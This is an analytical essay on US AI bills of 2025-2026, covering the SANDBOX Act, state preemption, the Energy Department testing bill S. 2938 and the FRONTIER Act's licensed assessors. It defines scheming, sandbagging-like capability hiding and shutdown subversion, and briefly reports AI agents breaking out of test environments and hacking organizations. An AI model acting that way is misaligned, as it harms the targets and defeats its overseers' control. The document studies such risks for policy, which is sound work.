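On September 10, 2025, Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act, named after the regulatory sandbox, an arrangement in which a company tries out a product under relaxed rules while officials watch. The bill would let a company apply to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy for a waiver or modification of a federal regulation that hindered its AI product. The office would send the request to the agency responsible for that regulation.

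Suppose a company has software that reads X-rays, and an FDA regulation requires a step the company considers pointless for AI. To request a waiver, the company would describe the product's benefits, its risks to health, safety and consumers, and how it planned to limit those risks. The FDA would normally have 90 days to respond. If it did not, the White House office could presume it had no objection. A waiver would last two years, and the company could renew it four times, for ten years in total. The company would have to report harmful incidents within 72 hours, and Congress would receive reports that could lead it to repeal the regulations.

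This is a reasonable way to find out whether an old regulation suits a new product, and the 72-hour rule is stricter than anything then in federal law for frontier developers. But the government would learn about risks only from companies that wanted relief, and the developer of a frontier chatbot had little reason to apply because it faced almost no AI-specific federal rules.

Approval by default is also worrying, because an agency that had lost staff could miss a deadline and so waive a safety rule without judging the request. Public Citizen, a consumer group, objected that the bill would make public safety optional. As in 2024, Cruz worried more about burdening companies that compete with China. The SANDBOX Act did not itself displace state laws, and he presented it as the first part of a larger federal framework.

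Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their mandatory testing bill later the same month. Also in September, California's governor, who had vetoed the 2024 bill, signed SB 53, a milder law aimed directly at frontier models. It requires large developers of models above 10^26 operations to publish their safety plans, and frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office. From January 2026, state officials would have a legal right to these reports, which federal officials could not demand.

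### The defense bill and the December order

Supporters of preemption tried again in November through the annual defense bill, which had been the last chance to pass the 2024 AI bills. Trump publicly called for a single federal standard, and House Republican leaders looked for a way to include one in the bill. State officials from both parties objected again, as did several prominent Republicans. In early December, Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, acknowledged that the defense bill was not the right place for preemption, and the final text left it out.

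Trump then acted alone. On December 11, 2025, he signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. An order cannot cancel a state law, since that takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a ruling that the state law is unconstitutional. So Trump gave instructions to the parts of the government that could put pressure on the states:

- The Attorney General had 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job would be to challenge state AI laws in court.
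- The Secretary of Commerce had 90 days to publish a list of state laws that conflicted with the administration's policy, and was to make states with such laws ineligible for some of their remaining broadband money.
- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.
- The Federal Trade Commission was to explain when federal law against deceptive practices overrides state laws that require an AI model to alter truthful answers.

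The funding condition resembles the one the Senate removed in July, but Congress had not voted for this one. A state could argue that the president may not add conditions to money that Congress has granted.

The task force faced difficulties too. One of its suggested arguments was that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate commerce between states. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument against a California law on pork, even though most of the farmers it affected were in other states. A law like SB 53, which treats California companies and outsiders alike, would be hard to attack on that ground alone. A First Amendment claim that a state is forcing companies to speak might work better against some disclosure rules. But even a weak lawsuit could discourage a small state from passing a law, because defending the law in court costs money.

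Trump also told two of his advisers to draft a federal law that would preempt conflicting state rules. It was to leave in place state laws on child safety, data centers, and how states buy and use AI. These exceptions addressed several of the concerns that had defeated the moratorium, but they did not mention state laws on catastrophic risks from frontier models.

### One national standard, or state law until Congress acts

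The case for a single standard is strongest for the models themselves. A developer cannot sensibly train a separate frontier model for each state, so the strictest large state may in effect decide what everyone in the country can use, including people who cannot vote there. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* counted nearly 100 state AI laws in force and nearly 1,000 more proposals. A startup may not be able to hire the lawyers needed to follow them all, as a large company can.

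Those totals include laws on faked images, political advertising and state agencies' own use of software, and very few of the laws would affect how anyone trains a frontier model. Developers can also comply with several reporting laws at once if their requirements are similar. The burden becomes serious when two states impose contradictory requirements.

The campaign for the moratorium made little use of a better argument for federal control, which is that the most serious risks from frontier models are matters of national security. California has no nuclear weapons laboratory of its own to judge a model's answers about warheads, and its officials do not see most of what intelligence agencies know about foreign hackers. A federal evaluator could do this work far better than fifty state ones. But this argument supports creating a federal evaluator with real powers, which the moratorium would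 not have done.

During the July debate, Blackburn made the basic case for the states, saying that Congress had failed to pass laws on online privacy or AI fakes and that "it is our states" that had acted, according to Virginia Business' *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states*. The Seattle Medium's *Senate Removes AI Regulation Moratorium* reports that opponents of the moratorium also worried that blocking the states without a comprehensive federal law would make it harder to hold companies accountable.

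State laws let Congress see how a rule works before applying it nationwide. If California's incident reports turn out to be useless, Congress can leave that requirement out of a federal law. State laws also give companies a reason to negotiate, because a developer facing several of them may accept a moderate federal law that replaces them. A developer already protected from state laws has much less to gain from any federal law.

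For this reason, whether federal rules come before preemption matters more than whether a single standard is better in principle. Someone can believe that frontier safety belongs with the federal government and still oppose preemption until the federal rules exist. Supporters of preemption can answer that Congress may take years to pass those rules, and that companies will meanwhile have to adapt to state laws that Congress later overrides. That is a real burden, but it seems less harmful than having no binding rules for models that improve every few months.

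Congress could compromise by setting a minimum standard, called a floor, and letting states go further. Or it could set a ceiling, which states may not exceed, but only for a narrow subject such as testing for weapons risks, leaving children's safety and consumer fraud to the states. Companies want a ceiling because a floor would still leave them with different rules in different states.

### Safety rules as the price of preemption

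Republicans held 53 Senate seats, so a bill outside the budget process needed at least seven votes from the other side to end a filibuster. After the moratorium failed, preemption would probably have to come with something Democrats wanted. Cantwell had already suggested what that might be when she said in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* that striking the moratorium would allow senators to work together on "a new federal framework".

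This gave sponsors of oversight bills more to bargain with. In 2023 and 2024 they could offer AI companies little more than a reputation for responsibility in return for new duties. Now they could offer relief from state laws, which the industry badly wanted and had sought twice in one year.

But the bargain also made weak federal rules more dangerous. The Cantwell-Young bill of 2024 would have done little harm if its voluntary tests had proved useless, because it left the states free to do more. Combined with a broad ban on state laws, the same tests could leave the public with less protection than before. Safety groups that had welcomed almost any federal bill in 2024 now had to ask which state laws a bill would override, especially once the House bills of 2026 themselves included preemption.

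## The 2025 bill for mandatory testing at the Department of Energy

On September 29, 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) in the U.S. Senate. The bill would require developers of the largest models to take part in a testing program at the Department of Energy for seven years. The department would use what it learned to advise Congress on permanent rules. The bill left the question of licenses for later, although the senators' 2023 framework, which never became a bill, had put licensing first.

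In the announcement from Senator Josh Hawley's office, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), Hawley said the risks of AI were growing "unchecked and underreported". Blumenthal said companies had rushed unsafe products to market, often without basic testing. Both mainly promised that Congress and the public would be better informed, which was less than they had promised two years earlier. The bill also partly answers CSET's criticism that the senators' framework proposed to license AI without defining safety or harm, because officials with a few years of test results would be better placed to define both.

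Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the bill, as it had the 2024 bill. The group's Brad Carson said in FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill* that if Silicon Valley is right that AI may surpass human intelligence, Congress needs to get serious about oversight.

### Which models and developers the bill covers

The bill covers any AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition by rule, such as a lower threshold or a test of capabilities, but the rule would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. The president could veto the resolution, and because the bill provides no fast procedure for it, 41 senators could block it with a filibuster.

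This keeps the department from widening its own jurisdiction, which may have mattered to Hawley, who distrusted the idea of an AI agency in 2023. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes the arrangement as a way to keep the threshold calibrated to reality. That seems optimistic about a Congress that had not yet passed any law on frontier models. According to the research that MIRI cited in 2024, the compute needed to reach a given level of capability halves about every eight months. The program's seven years contain 84 months, or 10.5 halvings:

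10^26 ÷ 2^10.5 ≈ 7 × 10^22

If the efficiency trend held and Congress left the threshold unchanged, by the end of the program a developer could match the weakest covered model with about 1/1,450 of the computing power and have no obligations to the department. The bill would still cover the largest new models, but it would miss a growing number of smaller-scale training runs that produced the abilities that had worried the senators in 2025. Biden's order set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for biological models, and the bill has no equivalent.

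The bill defines a developer as anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" a covered system for use in interstate or foreign commerce. The duties begin when a company takes steps to start a training run, so they apply even to models that no outsider has used. This avoids the worst flaw in the 2024 bill, under which a model arguably had to be accessible to American users before its developer had any duties. A company could still claim that a model it will never sell is not for use in commerce, but that claim would be hard to defend if its staff use the model to write commercial software.

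A hospital that fine-tunes a very large open-weight model to summarize patients' notes faces less legal risk under this bill than under the 2024 bill, but still faces some. Light fine-tuning is probably not a substantial modification, but the bill does not define that phrase, and an official might say that the hospital owns its copy of the model.

### What the testers would look for

The program would collect data on the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", which include loss of control, scheming, threats to critical infrastructure, and significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labor markets. They also include the risk that a foreign adversary, a terrorist organization or another adversary of the US government will turn a system into a weapon. Attempts at any of these also count.

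Hawley and Blumenthal's list covers models that act dangerously on their own, a risk that MIRI had criticized Romney and his colleagues in 2024 for overlooking. However, its coverage of weapons is oddly narrow because it is limited to adversaries of the government. The drafters might not have meant that term to include a lone American who wants to release a virus, although help for such a person was one of the main dangers in the 2024 bill.

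Scheming is when an AI system deceives its designers or operators, for example by hiding its true capabilities and objectives or by trying to get around oversight or a shutdown. Testing for it early makes sense because a model that hides what it can do may do badly on a test of weapons-related capabilities and appear harmless.

The definition of a loss-of-control scenario lists seven alternatives, any one of which is enough. Some are alarming, such as a system that subverts a shutdown mechanism or changes its own safety constraints without authorization. Others describe ordinary software behavior. One covers any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction", which, read literally, includes a chatbot that writes 150 words when its operator asked for 100. If testers counted every such case, the figures they sent to Congress would be useless.

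The bill defines artificial superintelligence as AI that enables a device or software to work autonomously for long stretches toward broad objectives, to match or exceed people at most tasks, and potentially to modify itself in ways that could plausibly escape human control. The word "superintelligence" usually refers to systems far beyond human ability, but under this definition a system that only matches people can qualify. Because the last condition includes both "potentially" and "plausibly", two competent officials could disagree about whether the same system met the definition.

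S. 2938 would not fine a developer because its model schemed, so the bill's loose definitions are a less serious defect than they would be in a law that punished developers for what their models did. But the Secretary may demand any information "necessary to carry out the program", so definitions that broaden the program also broaden what the Secretary can demand. For instance, the Secretary could cite the need to study the erosion of healthy labor markets when asking which employers use a model and for what.

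### What developers would have to hand over

Each covered developer would have to participate in the program and, on request, give the Secretary the necessary materials. These materials could include the system's code, training data, weights, interface engine (the software through which people use the system), and details of its training and architecture.

No earlier major Senate proposal had required this much. Biden's order did not require developers to hand over the weights themselves, and the 2024 bill left it unclear whether reviewers could request the model. With the weights, federal testers could examine the model's internal workings for signs of deception or measure how little extra training it takes to remove its safeguards, neither of which can be done by typing questions into a chatbot.

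A developer that violated either duty, or deployed a system without complying, would pay at least $1 million for each day of the violation. Deployment means providing access to a system outside the developer's custody, including by publishing its weights.

Biometric Update thought the fine high enough to deter even the largest companies from treating it as a cost of doing business. Some arithmetic with three imaginary developers suggests otherwise:

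| Revenue per year | Revenue per day | Minimum fine as a share of daily revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $54.8 million | about 1.8% |
| $2 billion | $5.5 million | about 18% |
| $200 million | $0.55 million | about 180% |

The largest developer could pay the minimum fine for a whole year, $365 million, with about one week's revenue.

The smallest developers would quickly run out of money under the minimum fine. They could still cross the threshold, since Clark estimated that the computing for 10^26 operations cost $69 million in 2024, and the price has been falling. A flat minimum is therefore hardest on the companies least able to hire lawyers. The bill sets no maximum, so a large company could face a much bigger fine, but the text does not specify who would set the amount or what would justify exceeding the minimum. The bill also drops the threat of prison, which was probably the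 stronger deterrent in the 2024 bill.

### Taking part is enough

News reports often described S. 2938 as an approval system. According to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market*, a model would have to meet "required safety criteria" before deployment, and developers would pay for each day a product ran without government clearance. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) referred to "testing and approval before deployment".

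The bill forbids a developer to deploy a system only while the developer is not participating in the testing program or has not provided what the Secretary requested. It sets no safety criteria or passing grade and does not require approval.

Under the bill, a developer that cooperates with the testing program may release its model whatever the tests find. For example, if a federal red team persuaded a model to help plan an attack on the power grid in nine attempts out of ten, the program would report this and recommend safeguards, but the developer could ignore them and release the model the next day. A developer that refused to hand over its training data could not release its model, even if the model was harmless. It would owe the fine even if it never tried to release it, because the refusal is itself a violation.

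S. 2938 does not define participation. It says the program must "offer" testing, which sounds optional, yet it requires developers to participate. If participation means going through the tests, a developer would have to wait for the testers to finish. The bill has neither the deadline nor the appeal that the 2024 bill provided, so a Secretary who disliked a model might well be able to delay its release by repeatedly asking for more documents, even without the power to refuse it.

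### Inside the program

The department would have 90 days from enactment to set up the program. Its red teams would need to be about as skilled as sophisticated attackers, and would have to use jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards) at least as good as those they expected in the real world. Some of the testing would be classified, which makes sense because a published test of nuclear knowledge would show readers which facts matter and let developers train their models to avoid exactly those questions.

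Where feasible, the program would also arrange classified assessments by independent third parties and blind evaluations, in which the assessors presumably would not know whose model they were testing. Developers would receive a formal report on the risks testers found. The program would recommend ways to contain dangerous systems and plan for emergencies.

The Secretary would send Congress a detailed plan for permanent oversight within 360 days of enactment and update it at least once a year. The plan would have to cover standards, certification and licensing requirements, and automated monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing. It would also include suggestions on whether the work needed more money, a new office or a new agency. Hawley and Blumenthal thus kept licensing as a possible result of the program.

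The program would have only 270 days between its opening and the first plan. Epoch AI had projected about 30 models trained with more than 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, and testing them one at a time would allow about nine days for each.

The bill provides no money for the testing program, as Coyle (2025) observed in *Review*. The department could borrow staff and computing time from other projects, and Congress could fund the program later, but red teams as good as a hostile government's hackers are expensive. The 2024 bill, by contrast, authorized $50 million for an office that would mostly have read developers' own results. Without funding, the department might also end up mostly reading developers' results, regardless of what the statute required.

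The most controversial assignment is to develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, if it seems likely to arise, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures". Reason called this ominous. But the Secretary could only list nationalization as an option. Taking over a company would require further legal authority, almost certainly a new act of Congress, and compensation for the owners. A government can reasonably plan for a technology that might escape human control, but naming the most drastic option in the text made the bill easier for opponents to attack.

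The program would end seven years after enactment unless Congress renewed it. The bill does not specify what would then happen to the weights and training data the department held.

### Why the Department of Energy

Neither senator explained the choice of the Department of Energy in his statement announcing the bill. Biometric Update points to the department's supercomputers and national security research, much as Romney and his colleagues had when they listed the department as an option in 2024. The department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) oversees the Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia laboratories, which design and maintain the country's nuclear weapons. These laboratories could check a model's answers about warheads. Other department laboratories study biology, chemistry and the security of the electrical grid.

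The department's expertise fits much of the bill's list less well. A nuclear physicist has no special insight into civil liberties or competition between companies. Experience with weapons also does not teach anyone how to detect scheming. That field is young, and much of the expertise in it belongs to AI developers and small research groups. The department would have to hire for that work, and the bill, unlike the 2024 bill, gives it no special hiring powers.

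CAISI was the obvious alternative to the Energy Department for running the tests. In *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026), the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy group, called CAISI a far more natural home for evaluations because it already worked with frontier developers and the national laboratories. The group was criticizing a draft by Marsha Blackburn that copied the Energy Department program, but its argument applies equally to S. 2938. The argument is persuasive for general testing, but CAISI would still need the laboratories' staff for nuclear questions, so CAISI and the department would have to cooperate wherever Congress put the program.

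Later drafts gave the department a role in testing without making it mandatory. A House discussion draft of June 2026 would have the department run a testbed program with NIST and the National Science Foundation, in which public and private laboratories would evaluate AI systems together, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

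### A license in disguise?

Reason reported that Dean Ball, who co-wrote the proposal to regulate large developers instead of models, called S. 2938 "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". This is literally wrong, because the bill gives nobody a veto based on test results, but it is much better as a warning about delay. A developer that cannot release a product until an official is satisfied with its cooperation is much like a license applicant, except that a well-written licensing law would give it a deadline and an appeal.

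Coyle accepted that the bill does not authorize the department to regulate developers, but thought that compulsory disclosure backed by fines amounted to regulation in practice and was certain to grow. He also noted that nothing in the text prohibits the department from regulating. That argument is weak, since an agency can regulate only if Congress grants it the power. His prediction of growth is more plausible, given that the bill requires a plan that covers licensing.

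Hawley responded in Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* that the bill was "pretty modest" and that someone had to track the national security risks. "Modest" is a fair description of what happens after a test, but few developers would apply it to the bill's demand for code, data and weights.

The Foundation for American Innovation objected most strongly to that demand. Weights that took billions of dollars of research to produce can fit on a thumb drive, and a second copy gives thieves another place to steal them from. The group counted 159 successful intrusions at the department between 2010 and 2014. Russian intelligence got into business networks at the department and the NNSA in 2020, and in July 2025 foreign hackers breached a Kansas City plant that makes most of the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons.

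Supporters can reply that the department does not keep warhead designs on its business networks, and that it has more practice than any AI company in guarding secrets from hostile governments. The Secretary could also leave weights out of a request, because the bill says only that a request may include them, and testers can do much of their red-teaming on the developer's own machines. But that decision would rest entirely with the Secretary, and the bill has no rules on storing weights, limiting who sees them or deleting them afterward. This is the bill's worst omission, because the department could end up holding the most valuable files in the industry, and a few more sentences could have fixed it.

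Coyle also worried that the department could share what it collected, either voluntarily or under the Freedom of Information Act. The act exempts trade secrets and classified information, so a public request for a company's weights would almost certainly fail. Voluntary sharing with other agencies is a more realistic concern.

Reason argued that the bill would take up time and resources American companies needed to stay ahead of foreign rivals. The burden depends largely on how long the tests take, which the bill does not specify. The Foundation for American Innovation preferred the existing system, in which companies voluntarily let CAISI test their models. That system works as long as every important developer agrees to testing, even when it suspects its newest model will do badly.

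### No duty to report incidents

S. 2938 defines an adverse incident at length but would not require developers to report one. The bill uses the definition only to specify what testers should measure. Daniel Ho, of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, has argued that pre-deployment testing is important but insufficient, and that lawmakers should combine it with reports of what goes wrong after deployment. Biometric Update applied his argument to the bill and found that the yearly updates to Congress only partly make up for the lack of such reports.

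An incident in July 2026 made the omission look worse. OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated test environment and attacked another AI company, as Blackburn (2026) recounts in *Americans Are Raising the Alarm on AI Harms*. Under S. 2938, the Secretary could have demanded details of the agents and their training, but only after learning of the incident from someone else.

Blackburn adds that three of Anthropic's models also reached the open internet during testing and hacked three organizations. Because these failures happened during tests, a federal red team would run the same risk. The bill requires the program to recommend containment measures based on its results, but sets no containment standard for the program's own tests.

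### Blackburn's draft and the push for a vote

The Senate referred S. 2938 to the Commerce Committee, whose chair, Ted Cruz, was then promoting waivers from federal rules. Legisletter's bill-tracking page, *S. 2938*, lists that referral as the latest action.

The program could also become law through Senator Marsha Blackburn's national AI framework. An early outline from her office already included it. On March 18, 2026, she released the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages, according to Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* (2026). *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section* shows that Title VI includes the program, the duty to participate and the ban on deployment by developers that do not comply. The shorter summary in the press release, *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), mentions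 only evaluation and data collection and does not say that participation is compulsory.

Her draft copied the program from S. 2938, which remained a separate bill. The draft would also end Section 230, create new liability for AI developers and declare that training on copyrighted work without permission is not fair use. Combining these provisions with the program made the program harder to pass, because each had powerful opponents with no particular interest in federal testing.

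In *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, Blackburn's office listed Americans for Responsible Innovation and Encode AI among the draft's supporters, though a group could support such a large draft for many reasons. In April, Blackburn told Mitchell (2026) that she expected the draft to be the legislation that moved forward in committee. Her September article still called it a discussion draft.

Hawley and Blumenthal kept pressing for their own bill. Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI's attack on the AI company Hugging Face, as Scripps News reported in *Senators from both parties question OpenAI*. In mid-September, the two senators wrote to congressional leaders asking for a vote. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) identifies the bill as S. 2938 by linking to its text. In their letter, the senators argued that recent attacks by AI agents had removed any doubt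 about the danger, and that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough."

The incidents strengthened the case for testing whether models stay under control, but Speaker Mike Johnson had signaled that the House would not act on AI before a recess that lasted until after the November election. Trump had also dismissed fears of an AI takeover as a hoax. People who spoke to Gold (2026) for *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* thought that only a different bill, which Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune were still negotiating, had a chance before 2027. Thune was the majority leader, so Hawley and Blumenthal were asking for floor time from a senator with a competing bill. By September 30, Hawley was also promoting a separate proposal on liability, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*.

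## House bills for licensed auditors and emergency orders, 2026

Hawley and Blumenthal wanted government laboratories to test frontier models. In the House, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed leaving most of the examining to private auditors supervised by the Commerce Department. They published a broad discussion draft in June 2026 and introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. Trahan began rewriting that bill in the fall, and Obernolte had not agreed to her changes by the end of November.

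### The Great American AI Act

Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4 to collect comments before introducing a formal bill (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The draft would require the largest frontier developers to publish safety plans, undergo outside audits twice a year and report critical incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million a day (Lau, Frame and Lennett, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). *Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) presents these duties as national versions of those in the leading state laws. The 269-page draft would also protect employees from retaliation for reporting dangers.

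The GAAIA draft would have established CAISI in law and tasked it with writing voluntary guidelines and standards for AI security, according to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. FedScoop, as cited in AI Brief (2026), put CAISI's funding at $100 million a year, or $300 million over three years. That is six times what Romney's bill authorized for an office that could block a release, although CAISI's guidelines would not have been binding. On June 25, the House Science Committee approved a separate bill from Obernolte to put CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

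The most disputed part was preemption. The draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws aimed specifically at the development of AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Accounts differ on how this would have affected the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the draft could preempt them, while the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that it would not. Trahan's office said that the draft would federalize them, which suggests that developers would have had to follow a national version of those laws.

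Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called the preemption a "generational mistake" and argued that it turned a floor under state laws into a federal ceiling (quoted in Roll Call, 2026). Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reported that 203 state lawmakers from 42 states also opposed the three-year freeze, predicting that technology companies would use it in court against other state laws. McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) noted that House Democrats' commission on AI found the draft inadequate. LawAI, a legal research group, considered it the best attempt yet at a federal framework, but wanted narrower preemption and stronger federal powers before Congress passed such a bill.

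### Which developers the FRONTIER Act covers

The sponsors divided the draft into 11 bills because a single bill could have gone to eight House committees, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The rules for frontier developers went into the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Obernolte introduced on July 23. Accounts that date it to June are describing the discussion draft. The House sent the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee and part of it to the Science Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*.

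The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier keeps the duties of the one below it:

| Tier | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun training, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | A frontier developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past three years | Register; publish and follow a safety framework; hire a yearly auditor; report on internal use |
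| Very large | A frontier developer with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the past three years | Retain a licensed assessor |

This is close to the company-based regulation that Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed. It spares small firms, including the hospital that fine-tunes an open-weight model, from nearly all the expensive duties. But a developer has to meet both the revenue and the spending thresholds to leave the lowest tier, so a laboratory that spent $12 billion of its investors' money over three years and earned only $40 million would stay there. It could train a very dangerous model for its own use without registering, writing a safety framework or hiring an auditor.

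A parent company with high revenue might push such a laboratory into a higher tier, because the bill counts the revenue of affiliates. However, the bill defines an affiliate as a company linked to another "through an intermediary", which, read literally, excludes a parent that owns the laboratory directly. The drafters surely meant to include direct ownership, and adding a few words would fix the definition.

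The under secretary who runs the program could raise any of the thresholds by regulation but could not lower them, as *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* points out. The bill directs this official to set thresholds that cover the models that present catastrophic risks. But if better algorithms made smaller models dangerous, the under secretary could not lower a threshold to cover them. Even the 2025 bill let the Secretary of Energy propose a lower threshold to Congress.

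### What developers would assess and report

Most of the duties concern "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition also requires that the model do one of three things: give someone help that is not publicly available with a CBRN or cyber weapon; carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evade the control of its developer or user. The definition covers loss of control, which MIRI had found missing from Romney's framework, but leaves out the effects on jobs and competition included in the 2025 bill's longer list.

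A large developer's safety framework would explain how the company tests for these risks, protects its model weights, responds to incidents, and decides whether to release a model or use it internally. The developer would choose its own risk thresholds, subject to minimum requirements that the under secretary would have to issue within 180 days of enactment. An outside auditor would check each year whether the company had followed its framework. This would test the company's honesty more than its safety, since a company could faithfully follow a poor framework.

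Every three months, or on another schedule agreed with the under secretary, a large developer would also send the government a summary of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of frontier models. Officials would learn about models still in internal use, which the 2024 bill arguably did not cover, but only through the developer's summary.

Large developers would have to disclose their owners when they register. A private company would have to name everyone who holds, or recently held, a stake of 5 percent or more, while a publicly traded company would name only an owner of at least 50 percent. A public company would therefore not have to disclose a foreign government's 20 percent stake, though a private company would. The penalty for developing or operating a frontier model without registering would be $10,000 a day.

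Any frontier developer would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, down from 15 days in the June draft, as *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes. Such incidents include theft of a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. Deception counts only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. If an incident threatened imminent death or serious injury, the developer would have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency.

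OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face shortly before Obernolte introduced the bill. The attack would probably have counted as a loss of control, although the bill does not define the term. The bill does not expressly require developers to keep agents contained during tests. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add such a requirement at a September markup, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

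The incident channel would also accept reports from the public, so an employee could use it. But the sponsors left out the June draft's whistleblower protections, so an engineer could lose their job for reporting an escape that the company preferred to keep quiet. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* sensibly recommends restoring the June text.

### How the licensed assessors would work

The bill would also require very large developers to undergo a stricter review by an "independent verification organization". Unlike the yearly auditor, this organization would judge whether the company's framework and safeguards were good enough. A new official, the under secretary of commerce for AI security, would write the rules for these organizations within 180 days of enactment and then license them.

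An applicant would submit a plan describing its tests and methods, the qualifications of its staff, and how it would get a developer to correct faults. The under secretary could grant a license only after finding that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan was adequate. The under secretary would have to revoke the license if the assessor lost its independence, failed to follow its plan in an important way, or used methods that technology had made obsolete.

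The assessor could see the developer's unredacted records, interview its staff and examine its systems, as far as the work reasonably required. The developer could impose narrow security rules, and the assessor would have to report any serious limit on its access. The government would not need to keep copies of anyone's model weights, which avoids the worst problem in the 2025 bill. The under secretary and the Attorney General could still demand the full report and the evidence behind it.

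Suppose an assessor finishes a critical report on March 1. It must send the report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time, which makes it harder for the company to negotiate changes before officials see a draft. By March 15 the developer must explain in writing how it will respond. The assessor then has a week to judge whether the response is adequate. By March 31 the developer must send the government that opinion and publish a redacted copy of the report. The assessor must repeat the assessment at least every six months, and must issue a supplementary report within seven days of deciding that an earlier finding no longer holds.

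These provisions do not require an assessor to approve a model before release. A developer could receive a report in March, finish a new model in April and release it in May, with the next full report not due until September. The under secretary could order an extra assessment sooner, but would first have to recognize that one was needed.

The assessor's standard is also looser than it may sound. Risk mitigation is "acceptable" if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Imagine a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of contributing to an attack that kills 100,000 people:

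0.001 × 100,000 = 100 expected deaths

An assessor who valued each life at $10 million would put the cost at $1 billion. A model that produced $5 billion in benefits for its users would pass, even though most people would find those odds of an epidemic intolerable. The more popular a product is, the more danger this standard can allow. A limit on the probability of the worst outcomes would prevent that, but it would occasionally block a very useful model.

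### Who pays, who chooses, and what follows a bad report

The developer hires its own assessor and presumably pays it. The bill bars developers from making payment for the yearly audit depend on the result, but it has no such ban for the licensed assessors, whose judgments matter more. It leaves their conflicts of interest to the under secretary's rules. It also does not limit how long a company can keep the same assessor or require the company to explain why it dismissed one.

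Few companies would meet the very large threshold. If an assessor had four clients that paid equal fees, losing one would cost it a quarter of its revenue, and even an honest assessor would be aware of that. Credit rating agencies were in a similar position before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own securities and could take their business elsewhere.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* defends the model by arguing that private specialists have more expertise and capacity than the government, and that competition will give them a reason to do good work. Fathom, an organization that promotes independent verification, also welcomed the prospect of a competitive market. The argument about capacity is right, and lack of capacity was a weakness of both the 2024 and 2025 bills. But assessors would compete for developers'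 business, and a developer might prefer the assessor that asks for the fewest changes.

The bill would hold assessors accountable mainly through their licenses. An assessor would lose its license if models it had verified failed to meet the standard, unless it had identified the fault and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored. This gives a cautious assessor a good reason to report faults in writing. But catastrophes are rare, and an assessor that approves a model with a 1 percent chance of causing one will appear to be right 99 times in 100. The under secretary could catch some of these mistakes by ordering a second assessment to check the first one's findings, which may be the office's most useful power.

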